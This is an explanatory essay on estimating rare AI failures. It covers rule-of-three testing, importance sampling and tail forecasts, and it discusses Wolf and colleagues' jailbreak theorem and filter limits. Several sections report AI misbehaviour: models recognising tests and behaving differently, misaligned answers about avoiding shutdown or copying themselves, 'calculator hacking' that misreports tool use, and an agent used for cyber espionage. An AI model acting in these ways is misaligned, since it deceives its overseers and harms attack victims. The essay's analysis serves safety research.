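A failure can be repaired only if somebody is still able to repair it afterwards. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for years that people can't count on this with a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and that such a system can't be kept safe indefinitely. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) makes this argument (the second author is evidently a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker). It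 lists picked locks, prison escapes, forged signatures and hacked computers, and maintains that every safety or security measure in history has eventually failed. It generalises from a timeline of AI failures between 1959 and 2016 that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". It then proposes a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system will eventually fail, and advises anyone whose system has not failed to "just wait longer".

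The paper offers no proof of this theorem, and Yampolskiy calls it a thesis when he restates it in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). The advice to wait longer also makes it impossible to refute, because no record of success, however long, could count against it. The historical list, like the reports of deleted databases, leaves out the successes, but it is still strong evidence that complicated systems tend to have faults.

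The more important step is that a single failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it, whereas people can change their passwords and carry on after an ordinary security breach. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker therefore conclude that the number of failures would have to be zero, and that this is unachievable. In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy compared controlling such a system to building a "perpetual safety machine". It would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug on the first try, and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sets out the interview's argument premise by premise, also argues that mathematical verification of software can approach certainty but never reach it, and that a system that modifies itself can store part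 of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee would cover it.

In terms of the lemmas, Yampolskiy's case depends on the yearly chance of disaster not falling fast enough. He argues that AI systems keep learning and changing, that they meet hostile people as well as ordinary users, and that defenders have to protect every weak point while an attacker needs only one. These are serious reasons not to assume a steady decline like the one that adds up to 2 percent. But they don't make permanent safety impossible the way physics makes perpetual motion impossible. It is mathematically possible for the total risk over all time to be small, and whether AI developers could achieve this is an open factual question.

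Software can be safe for a century even if it has bugs. To keep the total chance of disaster below 1 percent over a hundred years, the average yearly chance has to be below 1 in 10,000. That target is very demanding, but software could meet it with any number of bugs that don't lead to disaster. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker themselves wrote that the best anyone can hope for is a "probabilistically safe system", which leaves open how probable its safety could be.

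Fridman objected in the interview that there is a big leap from a system doing something unintended to a system destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that today's failures do limited damage because today's systems can't do more, and that the damage will grow with capability. His answer judges the danger by capability alone. Capability limits the damage a failure can do, but most failures of a powerful system could still be minor, just as most errors by an agent with full access to a database don't delete it.

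### Yudkowsky on failures that allow no second try

In a 2026 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related argument that hardly depends on repetition. He argues that humanity gets only one real attempt at superintelligence, because a bad enough failure would kill everyone, and he suggests calling this the "Irretrievability Problem". His historical examples are failures by careful people who had prepared well. In November 1982, engineers sent a software update to protect the ageing battery of the Viking 1 lander, which had been on Mars for six years. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could no longer send a correction. In 1993, NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past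 a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Ground tests had not reproduced those conditions.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI. He says researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but what they learn has to hold for a system that is strong enough to do so and may behave differently for that reason. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. He agrees that experiments are valuable, and says the Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without the experience of earlier missions. But he argues that useful experience can still fall short of what the decisive attempt requires.

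The essay makes a convincing case that a plan that relies on correcting mistakes has to allow for a mistake that disables the means of correction, and that a calculation that counts on learning from the first failure doesn't apply if nobody survives it. But the fact that a failure would be irreversible doesn't show how likely it is. Yudkowsky uses Germany's attack on France in 1940 to show how the French defences failed under their only real test, but the attack was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. Many space probes also work on their only try. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about AI because he also believes that developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft.

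Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had argued in response to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky that people will be able to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error with weaker systems. Both think people can learn something this way, but they disagree about how much of it will apply to much stronger systems, and historical analogies can't settle that.

Yudkowsky's argument requires a high chance of failure on the first attempt, whereas Yampolskiy's holds even if the chance is small, as long as it persists. The two can also be combined. If the first superintelligent system and each of its successors had an independent 1 percent chance of causing an irretrievable disaster, the chance of getting through a hundred such systems would be about 37 percent. Both arguments depend on the system's propensity to fail as well as its capability.

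### A rate in place of "eventually"

Aviation has long had to manage irreversible failures across a huge number of flights. Under American and European guidance for large airliners, any catastrophic failure condition, typically one that would destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from experience. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, a rate of about one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them.

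The limit still allows the failure to happen. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of a given failure of this kind during its life. For a fleet of 1,000 such aircraft, the chance is about 9 percent. The failure is certain over unlimited flying, but regulators approve the aircraft anyway because they have decided what rate people can accept.

The same approach can set a safety requirement for agents. Suppose a vendor with 10 million sessions a day will accept, on average, one unrecoverable deletion in ten years across all its customers. It will run about 36.5 billion sessions in that time, so the chance of such a deletion in each session must be no more than about 1 in 36.5 billion. The vendor can meet this limit by changing the model's behaviour, restricting its access or making deletions reversible.

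The aviation rules also cover failures with a shared cause. No single failure, however unlikely, may lead to a catastrophe, so designers duplicate critical systems. If two systems fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if a common fault disables both once in 10 million hours, the rate is a hundred times the limit. Using a second copy of a model to check the first could have this problem, because both copies may have the same flaw.

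Even in aviation, the figure of one in a billion doesn't apply directly to software errors. Engineers can use the records of many similar parts to calculate how often a pump or valve will fail, but they have no accepted way to do this for a mistake in a program. Certification instead requires stricter development and checking for software whose failure would be more dangerous. A vendor trying to show that its agent stays below 1 in 36 billion would have to find some other way to measure the chance.

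## Estimating rare behaviour before release

The claim that an AI system will eventually do anything it can do leaves out p, the chance of the action in one interaction. We can estimate p by testing the system many times and counting the failures, but the failures that matter most are usually so rare that the count is zero, which is compatible with very different values of p.

### What a clean test record proves

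Suppose that a vendor runs 1,000 independent test sessions and the agent never deletes a database. If p were large, such a clean record would be an extraordinary piece of luck, so the vendor can rule out large values. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make the record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

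If an agent passes 1,000 tests without deleting a database, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its deletion rate is about 0.3 percent. At that rate, it would delete 30,000 databases in ten million interactions. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. An agent that deletes a database once in 10,000 interactions has about a 90 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and it would delete about 1,000 databases in ten million interactions.

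The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate is above 0.3 percent, a run of 1,000 tests will show at least one failure at least 95 percent of the time. That doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 0.3 percent, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe about the rate before the tests.

The vendor in the earlier example wanted no more than one unrecoverable deletion in 36.5 billion sessions. By the rule of three, it would need about 110 billion test sessions without such a deletion to show this, which is 30 years of its entire traffic at 10 million sessions a day. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 173 billion sessions. If the vendor replaces the model after two years, the model will never run for that many sessions, and its successor may behave differently.

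### Why testing alone cannot show a very low failure rate

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. To show that a system's failure rate is no more than one in a billion per hour, the figure used for airliners, they would have to test it for 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand machines.

In their classic 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that requirements for ultrahigh dependability are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often still beyond what they can demonstrate. They wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the immediate trigger for the earlier paper was the requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below one in a billion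 per hour.

Even a long run of tests without a failure gives little assurance that a much longer run will have none. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate between 0 and 100 percent seems equally plausible. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the next m will also have none is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 such tests, there is an even chance that the next 1,001 will have no failures, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the next ten million will have none.

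The starting assumption treats an agent as equally likely to fail half the time as once in a thousand, which is pessimistic, since few people would think that of a commercial agent. Someone with good reason to expect a tiny failure rate, such as a server that refuses deletion requests, can be much more confident after the same tests, but the tests contribute little of that confidence.

Testing the parts of a system separately doesn't avoid the problem either. With 300,000 clean tests of each, a vendor can show that an agent and an automatic checker each fail no more than once in 100,000 sessions. If their failures were independent, both would fail together no more than once in 10 billion sessions. But the two may share a flaw, and the vendor would need 30 billion clean sessions to confirm that joint rate by testing.

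According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Events too rare to sample

If an event is much rarer than one in n, n samples will almost always contain no example of it. Sampling then gives an estimate of zero whether the true probability is 1 in 10¹⁰ or 1 in 10²⁰. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied whether other methods could distinguish such probabilities with the same amount of computing. They call this problem low probability estimation.

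Importance sampling, one family of methods, makes a rare event common and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose an agent deletes a volume in one session out of 10 million, and engineers alter the model to raise that rate to one in ten. In 1,000 sessions, the altered agent deletes about 100 volumes. The engineers can compute how likely each of those outputs was under the original model and under the altered one. If each was a million times less likely under the original, each deletion counts as one millionth of a deletion. The total is 100 millionths of a deletion in 1,000 sessions, or one in 10 million, which matches the original agent's rate and takes a feasible number of runs.

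The method can fail if the altered model rarely produces the event in some of the ways the original does. Suppose half of the original agent's deletions come from cleanup scripts, and the altered agent almost never writes one. The estimate will usually be half the true value, and nothing in the sample will show that anything is missing.

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random inputs, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's most likely output. They chose tokens that met this condition between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs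 that produced the token, gave the best estimates.

Wu and Hilton also tried methods that need no example of the event. These fit a probability distribution to the numbers inside the network and extrapolate to its extremes. One method splits the network's internal state in each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It assumes the two parts vary independently, which may not be true. These methods did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in them because importance sampling is likely to return zero when nobody can find an input that triggers the event.

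Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and data to test a method that reaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of internal states pass the first of nine thresholds, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, the probability of passing all nine is one in a billion, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. The recombination method tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities. The staged method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method did better in two of the three models and nearly tied in the third. The recombination method did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. A vendor choosing between the methods has to decide whether overestimates or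 underestimates would do it more harm.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) covers the rarest events with reliable reference values. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10 percent, because that takes about 100 occurrences. The paper's version of importance sampling retrains a copy of the model to make the event likely, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original so that it doesn't settle on a few easy routes. Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events across GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion). For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, estimates made from 128 samples after the retraining came within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95 percent of repeated runs, on average.

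In most of these events, a particular token appeared somewhere in a passage of up to 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could calculate the true probability separately, by adding up the token's probability at each step of ordinary passages. Nobody can use this method to check an estimate of how likely an agent is to delete a database. The retraining also needs a measure of whether the model is getting closer to the event, which is easy to define for a single token and much harder for a long series of tool calls. The vendor's target of 1 in 36.5 billion is more than 30 times rarer than the rarest event Yang and colleagues tested.

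### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The chance of a given behaviour varies enormously between queries. Suppose one query in 100,000 produces it half the time and the others almost never do. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1 percent chance of including one of these queries, but ten million queries after release would include about 100 of them and produce the behaviour about 50 times.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict rare behaviours from the test queries that come closest to failing. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. A single harmless answer reveals little about a query, but the elicitation probability can distinguish a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour from one with a 1 in a billion chance.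 When the behaviour is a specific answer, researchers can calculate this probability directly from the model's token probabilities.

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 a score of −2.22, and one half a score of 0.37. The score rises with p and can take any value, positive or negative, so extrapolating it never gives a probability above one.

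The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Under fairly general conditions, the theory gives reason to expect that the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line for high scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries have higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they look for the score Q that only one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. Then

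log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

and the elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q)).

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 10 have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one of those has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q is about −1.41 and the forecast for the worst query is about 1.7 percent. If the line were fitted to log p instead, the forecast would rise 100-fold for every tenfold increase in queries and reach 100 percent at 100,000 queries.

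Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, or 1.7 percent in the example. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one query in 51,000 would exceed 1 percent. The aggregate risk is the chance that the behaviour appears at least once when the model answers each query once. It is calculated using the earlier formula for repetition, with a different p for each query, and can be high even when every p is fairly low.

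In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries seeking dangerous technical information on each of 19 topics. Jones and colleagues computed the probability that each of four Anthropic models from 2024 would give one particular harmful answer. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast worst-query risk in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

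| Measure | Error of the tail forecast | Error of the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The forecasts of worst-query risk are therefore rough, but the tail method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model too early.

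Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, along with system prompts, the standing instructions a business writes for its product. Their method's average log error for worst-query risk was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. In the harder cases, where no prompt in the test set made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors were 0.19 for their method and 0.28 for the baseline. When they averaged over random sets of questions, the two methods did about equally well.

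These results are of limited use for predicting how an agent with access to a production database will behave. Answering a question about shutdown differs from resisting shutdown during a task, and Jones and colleagues warn that the answers may not reflect behaviour on open-ended prompts. Their test queries and later queries also came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask, and hostile users adapt to the model's answers. The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, so extrapolating from 1,000 tests to ten million interactions, a span of four, would go further than anyone has checked. A flaw that appears only with a new tool might not show up in the ten highest scores.

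The probability of one fixed answer is also a poor substitute for the probability of a harmful answer in any wording. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of the latter on a smaller scale by sampling answers repeatedly. The forecasts still worked fairly well, but the sampling took a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method shifts a model's internal activity towards unsafe answers and reweights the results to correct for the shift. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

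Their brute-force measurements also directly test the idea that enough tries will produce anything. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests under greedy decoding, but answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Olmo never gave a harmful answer to the other 82 percent. By the rule of three, this shows only that its chance of answering each of those requests harmfully is probably below about 3 in 10,000 per try.

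Small changes in wording mattered as much as repetition. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 percent in the worst rewrite. So even a precise estimate for one wording can be far off for another wording of the same request.

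They then used 30 percent of the rewrites to predict the worst cases among the rest, with good results. But they split the rewrites at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in that 30 percent, whereas real users will also ask for entirely new things.

### Rates measured from real use

The best way to get realistic queries is to take them from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, kept everything up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. Another model then graded each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they graded real conversations the same way and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations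 from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding those from business accounts or OpenAI's coding agent.

The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for forecasts based on those prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its advantage appeared mainly where behaviour had changed, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

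The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. In ten million such responses, there would be about 3,520 cases, while OpenAI would have expected 170 from the forecast. A test of 1,000 responses would have had a 70 percent chance of finding none.

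The error came mostly from differences between the test environment and the real product, and much less from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test used a different system from the product to generate responses, and they have since fixed this.

Calculator hacking is common enough to measure and does limited damage, but the method is much weaker for disasters. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10 percent, yet the failure would occur about once a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, a form of importance sampling. This still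 wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on a new tool, because none of the old conversations would involve that tool.

Researchers outside the company can't use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still low enough for outsiders to make rough estimates for ordinary chat. Whether public data would work as well for agents is unknown.

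### When a model can recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. A language model's behaviour depends on the text it receives, and a test may contain signs that it is a test. If those signs change the behaviour, the rate measured in testing will differ from the rate in use.

Suppose an agent deletes a database once in 1,000 ordinary sessions but never does so when a session looks like a test, and that 99 percent of the test sessions do look like tests. The measured rate will be about 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times too low. Running more tests of the same kind will only make the vendor more certain of the wrong number. Tests can also overestimate the rate, if a model treats an obvious exercise as a game and takes risks that it would avoid in real work.

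To measure how easy tests are to recognise, Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify complete records of the model's work as tests or real use. The copies labelled as tests 98.9 to 100 percent of the records in each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues were often as simple as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution".

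A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or behave differently as a result. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning. In traditional alignment tests, it explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. A grader also judged that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployments. These figures may be too low, since a model could respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning.

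Responses generated from real conversations largely avoided the problem. Their rates on all three of the study's measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents because they have to include the files, servers and error messages the agent would encounter. Connecting an unreleased agent to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

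Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with the company's coding agent. They then showed a GPT-5.4-based judge pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give. A more capable model might still notice differences that this judge missed.

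## When people try to bring the behaviour about

A forecast based on test queries is reliable only if people ask much the same things after release. Someone who wants a harmful answer will instead choose requests that make one more likely. In the argument from chance, p, the probability of the action on each try, stays fixed while the number of tries grows. Misuse needs a separate argument because a person who wants the action can raise p.

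If a model gives a certain harmful answer to one ordinary request in a million, someone who makes 1,000 ordinary requests has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it. But if a direct request for that answer succeeds once in 100 tries, someone who keeps asking will need 100 tries on average to get it, and has a 95 percent chance of succeeding within 300. Rewording the request can help even more than repeating it. In the Phi-4 example from Angell and colleagues, the worst rewording had an estimated success rate of 19 percent, which gives an 88 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries. Rewording can also bring back a token that truncated sampling had removed.

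The person also has to recognise a success. An attacker can check whether a stolen password works, but a beginner who asks for a technical procedure may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. If, out of every 100 answers, one is correct and 20 are wrong but plausible, the first answer that convinces the beginner is correct only about 5 percent of the time. An expert who can test each answer will discard the wrong ones and keep trying.

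Persistence is risky because a provider can notice repeated attempts. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success and a 2 percent chance of getting the account banned, a person succeeds before being banned about one time in three. With five accounts that the provider can't link to each other, the chance rises to 87 percent.

### How many people are willing and able

Very few users of a model would attempt a serious crime with it, but a popular service has a great many users. Suppose that N people have access, that a share w of them would attempt a certain harm if they could, and that a share a of those willing people have the skill and means. If they act independently, the formula for repetition applies, with people in place of interactions:

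P(at least one tries) = 1 − (1 − wa)ᴺ

The figures in this table are invented.

| People with access | Share willing | Share of the willing who are able | Expected number who try | Chance that at least one tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 10 | 99.995% |
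| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

A more capable system can increase the share of willing people who are able to make an attempt. If that share rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, an attempt goes from unlikely to almost certain, even though nobody's intentions have changed. Restricting access to 10,000 people then makes an attempt very unlikely, provided that willing people are no more likely than others to get access.

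The calculation should use the level of skill among willing people, which may differ from the level among the public. Suppose that 1 percent of the public could carry out the harm, but only 0.01 percent of willing people could. With 100 willing people, the chance that at least one could carry it out is about 1 percent. Using the public's rate would give about 63 percent.

People don't act independently either. One skilled person can publish a method that hundreds of others can then use, and a government can hire people with the skills it lacks. For a harm that only a few governments or criminal groups would attempt, it makes more sense to assess each of them separately than to multiply averages over 100 million users.

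### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

How many people are able depends partly on whether they can make a safety-trained model misbehave. By 2023, users were already tricking ChatGPT into playing characters that ignored its rules, a practice known as jailbreaking. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem that offers an explanation. They write the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture:

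P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. For example, a model trained on both polite and abusive writers might start a text in the style of an abusive writer with probability α. Every sentence gets a behaviour score between −1 and +1.

The theorem requires α to be greater than zero and P₋ to behave badly after every prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. The two parts must also be distinguishable, meaning that in a text drawn from P₋, each new sentence adds on average more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under P₋ and its probability under P₊. If these conditions hold, then for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

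The proof relies on Bayes's rule, which also tells a doctor how to revise the chance of a rare disease after a positive test. The prompt acts as evidence about which part the text comes from:

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Suppose α is one in a million. If a prompt is a million times more likely under P₋ than under P₊, the bad part's weight rises to about one half. If it is 100 million times more likely, the weight rises to 99 percent, and the model continues almost exactly as P₋ would.

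Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β sentences is enough to bring the behaviour about. With α at one in a million, ε at 0.01 and β at 3, this comes to 7 sentences. If training makes the bad part a million times rarer still, the figure rises only to 12, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/α. They conclude that training that weakens a behaviour without removing it can't make a model safe against hostile prompts.

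Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that safety training can make bad behaviour easier to bring out on purpose, even while making it much rarer. In their small experiments, β was about five times higher in a model after safety training than before it. Suppose that training cuts α from one in 1,000 to one in a billion but raises β from 1 to 5. The main term, log(1/α)/β, then falls from 6.9 sentences to 4.1.

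### What the theorem assumes

Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but the theorem also requires the bad part to keep behaving badly. Imagine a model that writes a rude sentence once in a million sentences, whatever came before. Rudeness always has a positive probability, yet no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because each further rude sentence makes a run of them a million times less likely, which leaves no fixed weight α for a persistently rude writer. Premise 1 provides only a positive probability, so it is not enough for the theorem.

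Real models respond strongly to context, and their training data includes writers who stay rude for pages, so the assumption is plausible for general traits. It is harder to justify for a rare and specific action. The theorem also doesn't show that a prompt can give a model new capabilities. If P₋ produces weapon designs that don't work, so will a model that a prompt has moved towards P₋. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, and Wolf and colleagues say longer outputs would need a score for the whole text.

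The paper tested the theory on Llama 2 models, with traits such as agreeableness. Nobody can extract the true P₋ from a model, so the experiments used a version retrained to behave badly as a stand-in. The fitted values of α ranged from about 1 in 10 trillion to 1 in 66 million. For one chat model, the theory predicted that about three sentences would be enough to bring out the behaviour, which was close to the observed result. This supports the mechanism for a personality trait in a small model from 2023, but it provides little evidence about long, difficult tasks in current models.

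Limiting prompt length could work as a defence in theory, but it is weak if β stays at 3, because α would have to be about 1 in 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ for the required length to reach 10,000 sentences. If the two parts become harder to tell apart as the text gets longer, the required length can grow much faster. A provider's standing instructions also lengthen the prompt that the theorem guarantees, roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more.

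### Filters around the model

Wolf and colleagues' main theorem doesn't cover filters, the separate programs that commercial products often use to check prompts and answers. The researchers do consider a program that samples n answers and picks the best-behaved one. It increases the prompt length needed to bring the behaviour about by only (log n)/β sentences, or about 2.3 sentences for 1,000 answers when β is 3. Unlike a filter, though, this program cannot block every answer.

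If a filter has a 99 percent chance of catching each harmful answer, independently of the others, it catches about 99 for each one that gets through, and each catch gives the provider a reason to examine the account. The chances may not be independent, though, because a person can look for wording that the filter misses every time.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models accept harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. They concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks. The theorem shows that no such filter can protect every possible model, but not whether one can protect a particular product.

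Other theoretical work also finds that safety training leaves some risk. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, modelled whole passages instead of single sentences and concluded that jailbreaking is unpreventable under their assumptions, including that harmful passages remain possible after safety training. They also proposed a change to training that made models more resistant, so developers can still make jailbreaking rarer. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, traced the weakness to the structure of the network and argued that, under certain conditions, there is a trade-off between removing it and keeping the model useful.

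Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested several models with filters. The rate of harmful answers fell as the filters used more computing, but levelled off above zero. They identified harmful answers by keywords, which can flag answers that only mention a danger, so some of the remaining harm may be measurement error. Their theory covers training that doesn't make any possible output impossible, but truncated sampling can still remove some outputs afterwards.

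### From a prompt that exists to a person who uses it

The existence of a harmful prompt doesn't show that anyone will find it, just as every encrypted file has a key that opens it but nobody will find a good key by guessing. Finding a prompt is easier than finding a key, because many different prompts may work and the model's answers can show whether the searcher is getting closer. But Wolf and colleagues' formula gives the length of a prompt and doesn't measure the effort of finding one.

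Finding a prompt that brings the behaviour about doesn't mean anyone will do harm with it. Some people who look for such prompts are researchers who report them to the developer. To do harm, the finder has to intend it, recognise a usable answer and have the opportunity to act on it. These conditions depend on people, so a theorem about text can't show that they will be met.

### An espionage campaign in 2025

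In one documented case, the attackers had the intent and much of the skill themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, banned the accounts over the next ten days and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

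The operators chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting stolen data. The operators approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In its shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

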